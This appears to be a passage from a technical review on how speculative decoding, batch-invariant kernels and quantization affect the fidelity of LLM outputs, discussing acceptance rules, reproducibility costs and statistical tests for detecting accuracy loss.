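Under the standard rule, a high acceptance rate shows that the draft model agrees closely with the target model, but under a relaxed rule it may show only that the check is weak. A service described as using "speculative decoding" may use either rule. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists three widely used serving systems that support relaxed checks, and finds that such checks weaken a model's resistance to attacks more than they lower its benchmark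 scores.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof requires $p$ and $q$ to be the distributions that the system actually uses. Sampling settings, such as setting a temperature or truncating the distribution, change the probabilities, so Leviathan and colleagues apply these settings first and use the adjusted values as $p$ and $q$. The draft model's settings may differ from the target model's, provided that the rule uses the draft model's adjusted probabilities.

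Suppose a program always drafts the most likely token, B, but its acceptance rule still uses the unadjusted value of 0.5 for $q(\text{B})$. Because the program drafts B every time, the correct value is 1, and it should keep B with probability 0.3. Instead, it keeps B with probability 0.6 and replaces every rejected B with A. Its output distribution is (0.4, 0.6, 0), so B is now more likely than A, and C never appears. The fault also doubles the acceptance rate, so the program would look better in a speed test.

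If the target model's settings change, the proof still holds, but for a different output distribution. In the translation experiments by Leviathan and colleagues, one draft model's acceptance rate was 0.62 at temperature one and 0.75 at temperature zero. An engineer could therefore gain speed by lowering the temperature and still call the method lossless, although users would receive less varied answers than they asked for.

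The guarantee also depends on the choice of reference model. Chen and colleagues point out that speculative decoding can be combined with quantization. If the target model is a 4-bit version, the output is guaranteed to match that version. Any damage from rounding the weights remains, as do the original model's errors and biases. A claim of losslessness is therefore incomplete without the model, precision and sampling settings it refers to.

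Finally, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, so Chen and colleagues claim only that the method preserves the distribution "within hardware numerics". Rounding errors at each step are usually tiny, but they can add up. If rounding shifts the distribution at each position by a total variation distance of at most 0.0001, the distribution over whole answers of 1,000 tokens could shift by up to 0.1. Much of that shift might be harmless changes in wording, but the per-token figure isn't enough to tell.

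### Why equal distributions can give different texts

At a temperature above zero, speculative decoding and ordinary decoding can produce different texts from the same random seed, even in exact arithmetic, because they use random numbers in a different order. Their output distributions can still be identical, just as two fair coins have the same distribution but can land differently. A tester would have to compare many samples from each method to find out whether the distributions match.

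At temperature zero, the texts would be identical in exact arithmetic, but on real hardware they can differ because rounding varies with batch size, as in the Feynman experiment by Thinking Machines. One cause is split-K, a common technique that divides a long sum among several parts of the chip and then adds the partial results. The number of parts can depend on the batch size. The same variation occurs when models are served from ordinary processors instead of graphics chips, according to the Thinking Machines article, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025).

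In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how such differences spread. They ran 350 requests one at a time on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then repeated them on a busy server, generating 512 tokens for each. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first differing token they had almost nothing in common position by position. The number of matching tokens therefore depends more on where the first difference happened to fall than on how large the underlying error was.

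Some of these differences change the final answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested SGLang, an open-source serving system, on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Varying only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of them, or 2.5 per cent. A comparison between an accelerated model and its reference could therefore find a few dozen changed answers even if the acceleration had no effect. The count doesn't show that accuracy fell, since some answers may have changed from wrong to right.

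Speculative decoding itself can trigger the problem, because the target model processes several tokens at once instead of one. A test in vLLM, another open-source serving system, requires the output at temperature zero to be the same with and without speculative decoding. The target model checks four tokens per pass with speculative decoding and processes one token per pass without it. The test passed on other hardware but failed intermittently on Nvidia's L4 chips. In *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, the developer monishver11 attributes the failure to arithmetic that varied with batch size, after also considering a scheduling bug.

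### What batch-invariant kernels fix

A kernel is batch-invariant if it gives a request the same result, bit for bit, regardless of which other requests are in the batch, how many there are, or the request's position in it. The kernels from Thinking Machines achieve this by always adding numbers in the same order. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted them, and vLLM now has a similar mode.

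Batch invariance makes text comparison at temperature zero a much better test. If the same request gives the same text on an idle server and a busy one, any remaining difference must come from something other than server load, such as the acceleration method. But the property applies only to one combination of hardware and software, and a different chip may still round differently. Adding in a fixed order also makes the rounding errors the same every time without making the sums more accurate.

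Invariant kernels alone may also not be enough, because serving software often chooses between kernels based on batch size. Xin and colleagues found that this choice is hard to check by reading the code. On one model, 18 configurations of a kernel produced bit-for-bit the same results as the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. In another case, changing only the width of the blocks in which an attention kernel processed its data altered 31 of 32 output probabilities. Testing every configuration of that attention kernel would have taken almost five days on a four-chip machine.

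*God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined released kernels written by AI agents. Of the 83 for which batch invariance was a meaningful requirement, 19 violated it. The usual correctness tests can miss this fault because they check whether a kernel's results are close to those of a reference, and a kernel can pass even if its results vary slightly from one batch to the next.

### What batch invariance costs

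A fixed order of addition prevents a kernel from adapting to the batch, so the chip often does less work at once. The early slowdowns were large. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports about 61.5 per cent for the original Thinking Machines kernels and about 34 per cent for SGLang's later version. The paper calls the first figure a loss of throughput, but it matches the increase in running time from 26 to 42 seconds in Thinking Machines' own test, which is a 38 per cent loss of throughput.

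Gond and colleagues measured a larger drop in throughput. A server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode and about 415 in deterministic mode. Only one request needed a reproducible answer, but deterministic mode slowed all 11 because they shared a batch. For one type of matrix multiplication, the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard kernel.

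LLM-42 borrows the structure of speculative decoding. The system generates tokens quickly with ordinary kernels, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that don't need reproducible output can skip the check.

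*CoRun* (2026) proposes a related approach, padding batches to the same shape. Most standard kernels already add in the same order whenever the batch shape is the same, so the server can keep using them. This could save considerable time. On a 235-billion-weight Qwen model, batch-invariant kernels added about 14 milliseconds to each decoding step for attention, and between 9 and 19 milliseconds for each of four groups of matrix multiplications.

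The newest results suggest that much of the slowdown is avoidable. DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 model from the start, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the slowdown during decoding as negligible. Xin and colleagues compared several methods on two models, each running on four H100 chips. Per output token, SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long as its normal mode, depending on the workload, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. Their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the faster kernels and holds constant the few values that would otherwise make the choice of kernel depend on the batch. Users must tune Detent for each workload and supply kernels that are themselves batch-invariant.

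These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different models, chips and workloads. Still, they suggest that reproducible output can be fast enough for regular use. As of late 2026, making output reproducible slows inference by anywhere from a few per cent to a factor of ten, depending on the software.

### What vLLM tests and what it doesn't promise

vLLM's documentation page *Speculative Decoding* calls the method lossless in theory, up to the precision of the hardware, and describes two main tests of the code. The first draws many samples from the part of the program that accepts and replaces tokens, and checks that they converge to the target distribution. The second checks that output at temperature zero is the same with and without speculative decoding.

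Each test can catch faults that the other would miss. The second test covers the whole system, including the target model's computations, but it can't detect the mistaken replacement step described above, in which the program draws from $p$ after a rejection. At temperature zero, $p$ puts all its probability on one token, so the faulty program would choose that token and pass. The sampling test would reveal the fault, because a few hundred draws are enough to distinguish (0.52, 0.36, 0.12) from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

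Smaller faults are harder to find. If a bug changed the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.601, a tester would need about a million draws before the difference reached two standard errors. A sampling test can therefore show only that the output is correct to within some margin.

The documentation also says that vLLM does not guarantee stable token probabilities, so the same request can produce different outputs on different runs. It lists floating-point precision and changes in batch size as reasons outputs might differ with and without speculative decoding.

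The batch-invariant mode addresses the second reason, but vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes it as a beta feature. The page lists the models on which developers have verified the mode, warns that it may reduce performance and excludes some ways of splitting a model across several chips. A list of planned work, vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization*, classes support for speculative decoding as "nice to have" and adds that it might be hard. Users therefore can't yet rely on getting both the speed of drafting and reproducible text.

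Such lists of verified models matter because a property verified for one model and chip may not carry over to others. In an early independent test of the first version of vLLM's feature, a student project described in *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test the model for which the developers claimed success, so their result doesn't contradict that claim.

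### How a guarantee differs from a metric

Repeated testing can inflate a quality score, as Gallego's bound allows, but it can't weaken the proof. Under the standard acceptance rule, no draft model can alter the output distribution, however many a team tries.

The standard rule also prevents engineers from trading output fidelity for speed. Under this rule, the acceptance rate is one minus the distance between the draft and target models, so one of the main ways to go faster is to make the draft model agree more closely with the target model. Under a relaxed rule, an engineer can get the same increase in speed by loosening the check, which is much easier.

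If the search can change anything the proof assumes, it can again gain speed by changing the output. The program that used the wrong draft probabilities accepted twice as many tokens as the correct one. An automated search that could edit the sampling code and was judged only on speed would select the faulty version. It would also select a lower temperature, a more lenient acceptance rule or a target model with fewer bits, if it could change those too.

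For the guarantee to hold in practice, a team has to fix the acceptance rule, the target model and the sampling settings, and then test the code that implements them. Testing the code is easier than measuring quality because the correct output distribution is known in advance. A tester can compare a sampler's output with a distribution such as (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) without deciding what makes an answer good. The team still has to decide that when it chooses the reference model, but not again for each new draft model.

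## Experiments: accelerated models against their originals

The mathematics of acceptance rules shows how far a shortcut can move a model's output distribution, but not whether the answers get worse. To test that, researchers run the same model with and without the shortcut on the same questions. Most of these experiments use tests with one correct answer per question, which software can mark easily, so they are better evidence about mathematics and multiple-choice questions than about conversation or long-form writing.

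### Relaxed acceptance on easy and hard problems

*Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* tests relaxed acceptance rules on target models with 8 to 72 billion weights. One of them is the min-p rule, known as SpecCascade. Its fair baseline is the same target model with min-p sampling and the standard acceptance rule. SpecCascade scored 0.38 percentage points below this baseline on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.67 points below it on AIME, a much harder American mathematics competition.

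The AIME figure is probably based on few questions. AIME has 30 problems a year, so if the researchers used one year's set, 6.67 points is two problems. The direction of the difference is still plausible, because under this rule the draft model sets the relative probabilities of the permitted tokens, and a small draft model is more likely to choose badly on hard problems.

The study also tested relaxed rules in EAGLE-3, a speculative decoding system that drafts a branching tree of continuations instead of a single sequence, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 as the target model. It added a second rule, typical acceptance, which keeps any drafted token whose probability exceeds a threshold, which is lower when the target model is uncertain. The matched baseline, η-sampling, allows the same tokens but samples them in proportion to the target model's probabilities.

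The table gives accuracy in per cent on 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 378 programming tasks (MBPP+), 220 questions in 44 languages (INCLUDE) and 200 tasks that involve calling software tools (BFCL). The scores for each truncation or relaxed rule are averages over its several settings.

| Method | Tokens per second on MATH | MATH | MBPP+ | INCLUDE | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless, no truncation | 140 | 73.2 | 59.3 | 35.5 | 86.0 |
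| Lossless, min-p sampling | 143 | 76.9 | 61.8 | 37.0 | 86.6 |
| SpecCascade | 153 | 76.2 | 60.7 | 33.3 | 85.4 |
| Lossless, η-sampling | 140 | 76.1 | 62.2 | 36.7 | 86.3 |
| Typical acceptance | 163 | 69.8 | 56.9 | 27.9 | 81.4 |

On MATH, typical acceptance was 16 per cent faster than its matched baseline and gave 8 per cent fewer correct answers. If the answers are equally long, a user would still get about 7 per cent more correct answers per second, but also almost 50 per cent more wrong ones. On the programming and tool tasks, the extra speed roughly makes up for the errors. On INCLUDE, correct answers per second fall by about 7 per cent even though the system produces tokens 23 per cent faster.

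### How the wrong baseline hid the loss

Min-p truncation alone raises the target model's accuracy on MATH by 3.7 points, because it discards unlikely tokens that can derail an answer. SpecCascade is 3 points more accurate and 9 per cent faster than lossless decoding without truncation, but 0.7 points less accurate than the target model with min-p. According to the study, earlier work on these acceptance rules credited them with a benefit that came from truncation.

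A team that changes the sampling settings and the acceptance rule together can't tell which one changed the accuracy, and a gain from one can hide a loss from the other.

Typical acceptance did worse than even the untruncated baseline on all four tests. The study partly explains this with a theorem about draft models. In ordinary speculative decoding, the distortion from these rules shrinks to zero as the draft model approaches the target model, but in EAGLE-3 some distortion remains however good the draft model is. All four tests have answers that software can check, so the results don't cover open-ended writing, which is what researchers developed truncated sampling for.

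### Relaxed rules that kept quality

Some relaxed rules did little or no measurable harm. With a 72-billion-weight Qwen model as the target and a 0.5-billion-weight model as the draft, the lenient rule of Leviathan and colleagues scored within noise of lossless decoding on all four tests. The researchers traced this to the rule's cap, which limits how much more likely any token can become than under lossless decoding. When they kept the cap but altered the rest of the rule, the model solved 75.1 to 75.9 per cent of the MBPP+ tasks, compared with 75.7 per cent for lossless decoding. Without the cap, it solved 50.3 to 66.1 per cent.

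The cap also limits the gain in speed. On MBPP+, the capped versions accepted about 5.6 tokens per pass, only slightly more than lossless decoding, which accepted 5.4. The uncapped version that solved the fewest tasks accepted 9.2, so ranking the versions by tokens accepted per pass would have put it first.

AutoJudge replaces the fixed rule with a small trained classifier. It creates training examples by substituting the draft model's token for the target model's, letting the target model finish the answer, and marking the substitution as harmless if the final answer stays the same. With the Qwen models, AutoJudge scored higher on MATH than lossless decoding while accepting more tokens per pass. The paper's main text reports the same result for a smaller pair of Llama models, but its appendix shows that pair scoring the same as lossless decoding or slightly lower.

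AutoJudge's output no longer follows the target model's distribution, so fidelity fell, while the share of correct answers rose. But its training examples are based only on the final answer, so the explanations could have become less clear without affecting that share.

The result also depends on the classifier's training data. When 90 per cent of the data came from mathematics problems and 10 per cent from programming problems, the Qwen model averaged 83.1 per cent on MATH. With the proportions reversed, it averaged 64.5 per cent, and its score on the programming tasks also fell, from 76.7 to 57.9 per cent. The second classifier accepted more tokens per pass on every test, so a team choosing between the two by speed would have picked the one that lowered the model's scores more.

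### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Quantization slightly changes all of a model's probabilities, and a benchmark total can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After quantization, 5 of those answers become wrong and 5 of the other 30 become right. Accuracy is 70 per cent both times, but 10 answers have flipped.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a measure of the effects of compression. They tested Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 billion to 70 billion weights, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Across six quantization schemes, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the 16-bit model's, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. One 8-bit scheme caused hardly any flips. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-weight Llama flipped on 3 to 8 per cent of answers, fewer than was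 typical of smaller models. Removing a model's last layers, which resembles early exit, caused flips almost in proportion to the number of layers removed, even where accuracy had not fallen.

Losses and gains nearly cancel, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong one can become right in only one, because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers and so change them more often. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the 70-billion-weight Llama's first choice led its second by an average of 0.76 in probability when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. In one 4-bit version, 5.0 per cent of the right answers changed, compared with 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

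If such a model starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000, it loses 30 of them and changes 53 of its wrong answers. If between a third and a half of those 53 become correct, the model gains 18 to 26 right answers. Accuracy then falls by only about 0.4 to 1.2 points, even though around 50 answers switch between right and wrong.

Some answers change without any acceleration. Xin and colleagues found that server load alone changed 2.5 per cent of answers to GSM8K. Dutta and colleagues found that two quantization schemes flipped 12 to 30 per cent of answers on the same test. The two experiments used different models and software, but server load is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

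All ten flips in the example count as failures of fidelity, even though they cancel out in the average score on that test. A company that replaces the model behind an existing product may care more about the five new errors than the five new successes, because its customers already rely on the answers that used to be right.

### Correctness agreement

Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose a related measure, correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that both versions answer correctly. In the example it is 65 per cent. If $A_0$ and $A_q$ are the accuracies of the original and quantized models and $C$ is their correctness agreement, the share of flips is

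$$F = (A_0 - C) + (A_q - C) = A_0 + A_q - 2C$$

The first bracket contains the answers that became wrong, and the second contains those that became right. When both accuracies are 70 per cent, $C$ can be from 40 to 70 per cent, so flips could make up from 0 to 60 per cent of the questions without any change in accuracy.

Rababah and colleagues tested four models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights on three multiple-choice benchmarks, at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. The highest agreement was 68.2 per cent, for a 6-bit version of Mistral-7B on school science questions, and they interpret this as a flip rate of 31.8 per cent. But the 31.8 per cent also includes questions that both versions got wrong. The two versions' accuracies were 80.8 and 71.0 per cent, so the formula gives a flip rate of about 15 per cent.

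Even 15 per cent may overstate the effect of rounding. Mistral's accuracy dropped by almost 10 points between the original and the 8-bit version, then stayed at about 71 per cent down to 4 bits. The mildest rounding is unlikely to do nearly all the harm, so the researchers may have scored the original differently from the other versions. Comparisons among the quantized versions are safer. Agreement with the original was 67.8 per cent at 8 bits, 68.0 per cent for one of the 4-bit versions and 65.3 per cent at 2 bits, which suggests moving from 8 bits to 4 changed little on this test.

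### The case for 8-bit floating point

The best evidence that quantization can be nearly harmless comes from Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?* They ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion weights, covering knowledge, mathematics, programming, instruction following and chat. They call 8-bit floating point "effectively lossless". On one group of academic tests, the 70-billion-weight model averaged 84.4 per cent at 16 bits and 84.2 per cent at 8 bits, while the largest model went from 86.8 to 86.9 per cent. On programming tasks, the largest model solved 86.8 per cent before quantization and 87.0 per cent after.

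On four H100 chips, the 8-bit version of the 70-billion-weight model served an average of 1.77 times as many queries per second as the original. Converting the largest model to 8 bits gave a threefold gain in speed on 16 chips.

"Lossless" here means that the 8-bit model's scores on the researchers' benchmarks did not measurably fall. Its output distribution still changed. At temperature zero, the quantized models' answers to chat prompts often used different words from the originals'. A word-overlap score, where 1 means complete overlap, averaged about 0.7 for the two larger models and 0.62 for the smallest. Scores for similarity of meaning were above 0.9.

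Scores fell more for smaller models and with fewer bits. Kurtić and colleagues also tested models trained to reason at length, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, and sampled 20 answers per question to reduce noise. In 8-bit floating point, every model kept at least 99 per cent of its average score. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-weight model's score fell from 76.2 to 75.0, while the smallest model's fell from 50.0 to 46.8.

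How much quality a quantized model loses depends on careful tuning as well as the number of bits. In an earlier study, the 405-billion-weight Llama lost 10 points on a set of hard academic tests when run with 8-bit integer arithmetic. With better tuning, Kurtić and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.7 points.

### Reasoning and other languages

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports results that are less favourable to quantization. It compares seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets, mainly using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows some of the Llama scores as percentages. AWQ, GPTQ and SmoothQuant are quantization methods.

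| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens per second | MMLU (English) | Knowledge in 14 languages | GSM8K | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41,498 | 61.4 | 56.0 | 76.8 | 30.2 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 38,150 | 61.2 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 22.0 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 41,562 | 61.4 | 49.3 | 71.6 | 19.8 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 55,109 | 58.8 | 51.5 | 73.1 | 24.0 |
| Minitron-Depth | 78,606 | 60.9 | 42.8 | 30.0 | 5.6 |

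The GPTQ version matched the original on English MMLU but lost 6.7 points on a similar test in 14 languages. The corresponding loss for Qwen was 1.3 points, so the size of the loss depends on the model.

Minitron-Depth is a separate case because it is effectively a new, smaller model. Its developers removed half of the original model's layers and retrained the rest to imitate the original. Even so, it shows that judging a model by speed and one popular benchmark can be badly misleading. It was almost twice as fast as the original and scored within about half a point of it on MMLU, but solved fewer than half as many of the school mathematics problems.

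Kurtić and colleagues found no loss on GSM8K when they compressed an 8-billion-weight Llama to 4 bits with GPTQ, while von Rad and colleagues found a 5-point loss with the same model and method. The two teams used different prompts. Kurtić and colleagues also tuned the rounding and chose better calibration data (the sample texts that guide the rounding), while von Rad and colleagues used default settings. Someone who downloads a "4-bit GPTQ" model may get either result.

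Von Rad and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law explains why knowledge survives compression better than reasoning. Developers usually validate compression methods on tests like MMLU, so the field may have selected methods that preserve those scores. One experiment supports this in part. Pruning methods use calibration data to decide which weights to delete. When the researchers calibrated with reasoning problems instead of ordinary web text, a pruned Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9 to 55 per cent. The change did not significantly help the quantized models, whose losses may have another cause, such as small errors that add up over a long chain of reasoning.

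### Bias and refusals

Von Rad and colleagues also tested whether compressed models that retain their performance also retain their safety. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, the share of performance retained had almost no correlation with the share of safety retained (−0.04). The correlations for fairness and privacy were 0.36 and 0.33, neither statistically significant. With so few combinations, the study could easily miss a real correlation of that size, so it doesn't show that these traits are unrelated to performance. But it does give a reason to test them directly. On Llama, for example, GPTQ kept almost all of the original's knowledge score but only 84 per cent of its safety score, while AWQ kept at least 98 per cent of both.

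Quantization can change a model's bias on individual questions, just as it can change accuracy. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested three models with 3.8 billion to about 7 billion weights on 12,148 multiple-choice questions about social groups. Each question gave too little information to answer, so the right response was "unknown". They took the questions on which a full-precision model never chose the stereotyped answer in five attempts, then counted how many received that answer at least once after quantization. The share was under 1 per cent at 8 bits, 2.2 to 5.6 per cent at 4 bits, and 6.0 to 21.1 per cent at 3 bits.

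This count starts from questions with no stereotyped answers, so it can only go up, and chance alone would add a few on a second run. The low figures at 8 bits suggest that chance contributed little. But where a full-precision model had always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit version did so only about 71 per cent of the time. Over all questions, stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5 to 24.2 per cent.

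Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a sample of text, did not reliably indicate how often a model would give new stereotyped answers. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by 27 per cent for Qwen and 10 per cent for Mistral. Yet Mistral gave stereotyped answers to 17.7 per cent of the questions it had previously answered without bias, compared with only 6.0 per cent for Qwen.

According to *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), Hua and colleagues found that quantization flipped bias on up to 21 per cent of items without changing total bias scores. The Korean study's own 4-bit test, a single run on a 27-billion-weight model, showed no detectable change in either quantity measured.

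Multiple-choice questions can't show what a model writes when its answer is open-ended. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) gave models the opening of an article that expressed a stereotype and asked them to continue it. At full precision, Qwen3.6-27B challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype in 86 per cent of its answers and Gemma-4-31B did so in 63 per cent, as judged by another AI model. The share of these answers, which Ferrara calls rebuttals, fell by at most about 1 percentage point in the versions tested down to 4.0 bits per weight, but by 25 to 54 points in all four versions tested at 2.8 bits and below. One of those four was a 1-bit model that its developers had retrained from Qwen.

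Qwen and Gemma lost rebuttals for different reasons. At 2.3 bits, Qwen only repeated the opening in 53 per cent of its answers, and a timing test would count those tokens like any others. At 2.2 bits, Gemma kept writing but endorsed the stereotype in 45 per cent of its answers, up from 28 per cent. A second AI judge put that rise at 5 points instead of 17, so its true size is uncertain.

Standard safety checks detected only part of this, and those whose scores changed did not measure rebuttals. Gemma's score on a multiple-choice bias test rose from 98.7 to 100 per cent at 2.2 bits, while its refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.7 points. The 1-bit model still refused 98.8 per cent of harmful requests, although its rebuttals fell by 28 points and its endorsements rose by 20.

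Ferrara's good results at 4 bits and Rath and Maliakkal's poor ones at 3 do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments differ in precision, model size and type of question. Ferrara found that files labelled "3-bit" stored 4.0 to 4.3 bits per weight, because their makers had kept some parts of the model at higher precision. Ferrara tested no version between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, a range that may well include Rath and Maliakkal's 3-bit models. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the version tested, and that developers should state that version's precision. Because labels can be wrong, developers should also measure the precision.

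### Long contexts and the attention cache

Kurtić and colleagues tested long contexts with the RULER benchmark, whose tasks include finding and combining facts in texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The 8-billion-weight Llama scored 82.8 at full precision and in both 8-bit formats, and 81.1 at 4 bits. The 70-billion-weight model fell from 83.3 to 82.2 at 4 bits. They did not run the largest model on it because of the cost.

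These experiments quantized the weights and, in the 8-bit formats, the intermediate values that pass between layers. Kurtić and colleagues leave open the effect of compressing the attention cache. They say that earlier methods that quantized the cache as well as the weights and intermediate values still lost accuracy.

A good RULER score for a model with quantized weights is therefore weak evidence about a system that also compresses its cache. Errors in the cache could matter most when an answer depends on a detail from many pages back. A benchmark of short questions would barely test the cache. A better test would vary only the cache compression and report scores for each context length.

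### The same weights on different serving engines

Changing the software that runs a model can alter its answers, even without deliberate compression. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models with 4 billion to 30 billion weights on five serving engines and on Transformers, a widely used library that they took as the reference. They kept the weights, chip, 16-bit precision and prompts the same, set the temperature to zero and processed one request at a time. The tests covered school mathematics, science, factual questions and programming.

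The largest difference was on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 78.5 per cent with Transformers and 61.9 per cent with the Ollama engine. Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of the gap. It added an extra token to the start of the prompt, and removing that token raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalised repetition, which is harmful in mathematics because a solution often has to repeat numbers and phrases. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

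On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's answers were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter with Ollama than with Transformers, and its accuracy was 6 points lower. Shorter answers finish sooner, so they would appear as a gain in speed if speed were measured in requests completed per minute.

Smaller differences remain once prompts and settings match. Prefix caching reuses earlier work on repeated prompt text. Turning it off changed one model's accuracy on the science questions by 3.5 points on Ollama and by half a point in the opposite direction on another engine. The test has only 198 questions, so 3.5 points is seven answers. No single optimisation consistently raised or lowered accuracy, as one would expect if rounding differences changed answers in arbitrary directions.

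The effect also varied by model. GSM8K scores varied across all the software by less than half a point for the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 and by less than a tenth of a point for the 30-billion-weight version. The 7-billion-weight reasoning model's vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine.

A speed comparison between two engines also compares their default settings, unless the tester has matched them. Readers of published research often can't check whether the settings were matched. Pape and colleagues used an AI model to search more than 35,000 conference papers and found 2,257 that ran open models locally without releasing code. Only 36 per cent of those papers named the software that produced their results.

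## Experiments: which fidelity measures track quality

When a team publishes a quality figure beside its speed figure, both are proxies. The quality figure is usually perplexity, a measure of agreement with the original model, or a benchmark score. Any of these can hold steady while answers get worse, or change while answers stay just as good. Several studies from 2026 test how closely such measures follow quality.

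### What each measure observes

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text, so a lower figure means better prediction. If the original model gives each token in a two-token text a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. A compressed model that gives the same tokens 0.25 and 1 also has a perplexity of 2, although both predictions have changed a lot. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization behaves roughly like this, adding symmetric noise that mostly cancels in the average.

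Token agreement is the share of positions at which two models have the same most probable token. It gives a changed comma the same weight as a changed digit, and it doesn't measure changes in the probabilities that leave the top token the same.

KL divergence compares the full distributions. If $p$ is the original model's distribution at some position and $q$ the accelerated model's, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

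The KL divergence between the distributions (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) from the speculative decoding example is 0.09. KL divergence has no upper limit, and rare tokens can dominate it. If a model lowers one token's probability from 1 per cent to one in ten billion, the divergence is about 0.17, almost twice that of the earlier example, while the total variation distance is 0.01.

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) proposed the expected acceptance rate (EAR) as a measure of a compressed model's fidelity. EAR is the acceptance rate from speculative decoding (one minus the total variation distance), averaged over positions.

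Benchmark accuracy and judged quality measure the answers themselves. Accuracy requires an answer key and scores each answer only as right or wrong. A human or AI judge can also rate explanations and essays, but may be inconsistent or biased.

### Comparing answers question by question

Benchmark scores are noisy, and the usual way of comparing two of them exaggerates the noise. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) propose a one-sided version of McNemar's 1947 paired test, which uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

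Suppose the original model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. The accelerated model gets 12 of those wrong and 3 of the others right, so it scores 61. If the two models were equally good, each of the 15 changed answers would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 12 or more losses would be

$$\frac{\binom{15}{12}+\binom{15}{13}+\binom{15}{14}+\binom{15}{15}}{2^{15}} = \frac{576}{32{,}768} \approx 0.018$$

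That is below the conventional 5 per cent threshold, so the loss is statistically significant. A test that treated 70 and 61 as scores on two unrelated sets of questions would give about 9 per cent, and a reader might then dismiss the drop as noise.

Kübler and colleagues compared two modified versions of an 8-billion-weight Llama with the original on 25,282 questions. They counted flips, which are answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The first version, in 8-bit floating point, lost 1,095 right answers and gained 1,106. The second kept the original weights but used 8 bits for the attention cache and attention arithmetic, and it lost 1,241 and gained 1,042. The flip rates were almost equal, at 8.7 and 9.0 per cent, so counting flips alone would not have separated the two versions. Only the second lost accuracy, by 0.79 points. If it were as good as the original,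 an imbalance that large would occur about once in 60,000 tests.

The researchers also ran four null controls, which are comparisons whose true difference should be zero. They repeated the original run, switched to another serving engine, used one chip instead of eight, and used an older chip. Between 1.3 and 2.8 per cent of answers flipped, but losses and gains nearly balanced, and the test flagged none of the controls.

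Their claim to detect a drop as small as 0.3 points is less secure. It depends on a 70-billion-weight Llama with an 8-bit cache, which lost 453 correct answers and gained 395. The researchers combine the benchmarks in three ways and flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5 per cent. This rule could raise the false-alarm rate to up to 15 per cent. For this model the p-values were 2.5, 4.6 and 7.6 per cent.

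Large faults are easy to find this way. A 4-bit version of the same 70-billion-weight model scored 18 per cent instead of 57. The researchers suspect a bug in vLLM, because the drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the model in another library. The drop was large enough to notice without the paired test, but measuring throughput alone would not have revealed it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

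If the worked example had only 33 questions, with 4 answers lost and 1 gained, accuracy would still fall by 9 points, but the probability would rise to 19 per cent and the drop would not be statistically significant. Almost any accelerated model will pass this test if the benchmark is small enough.

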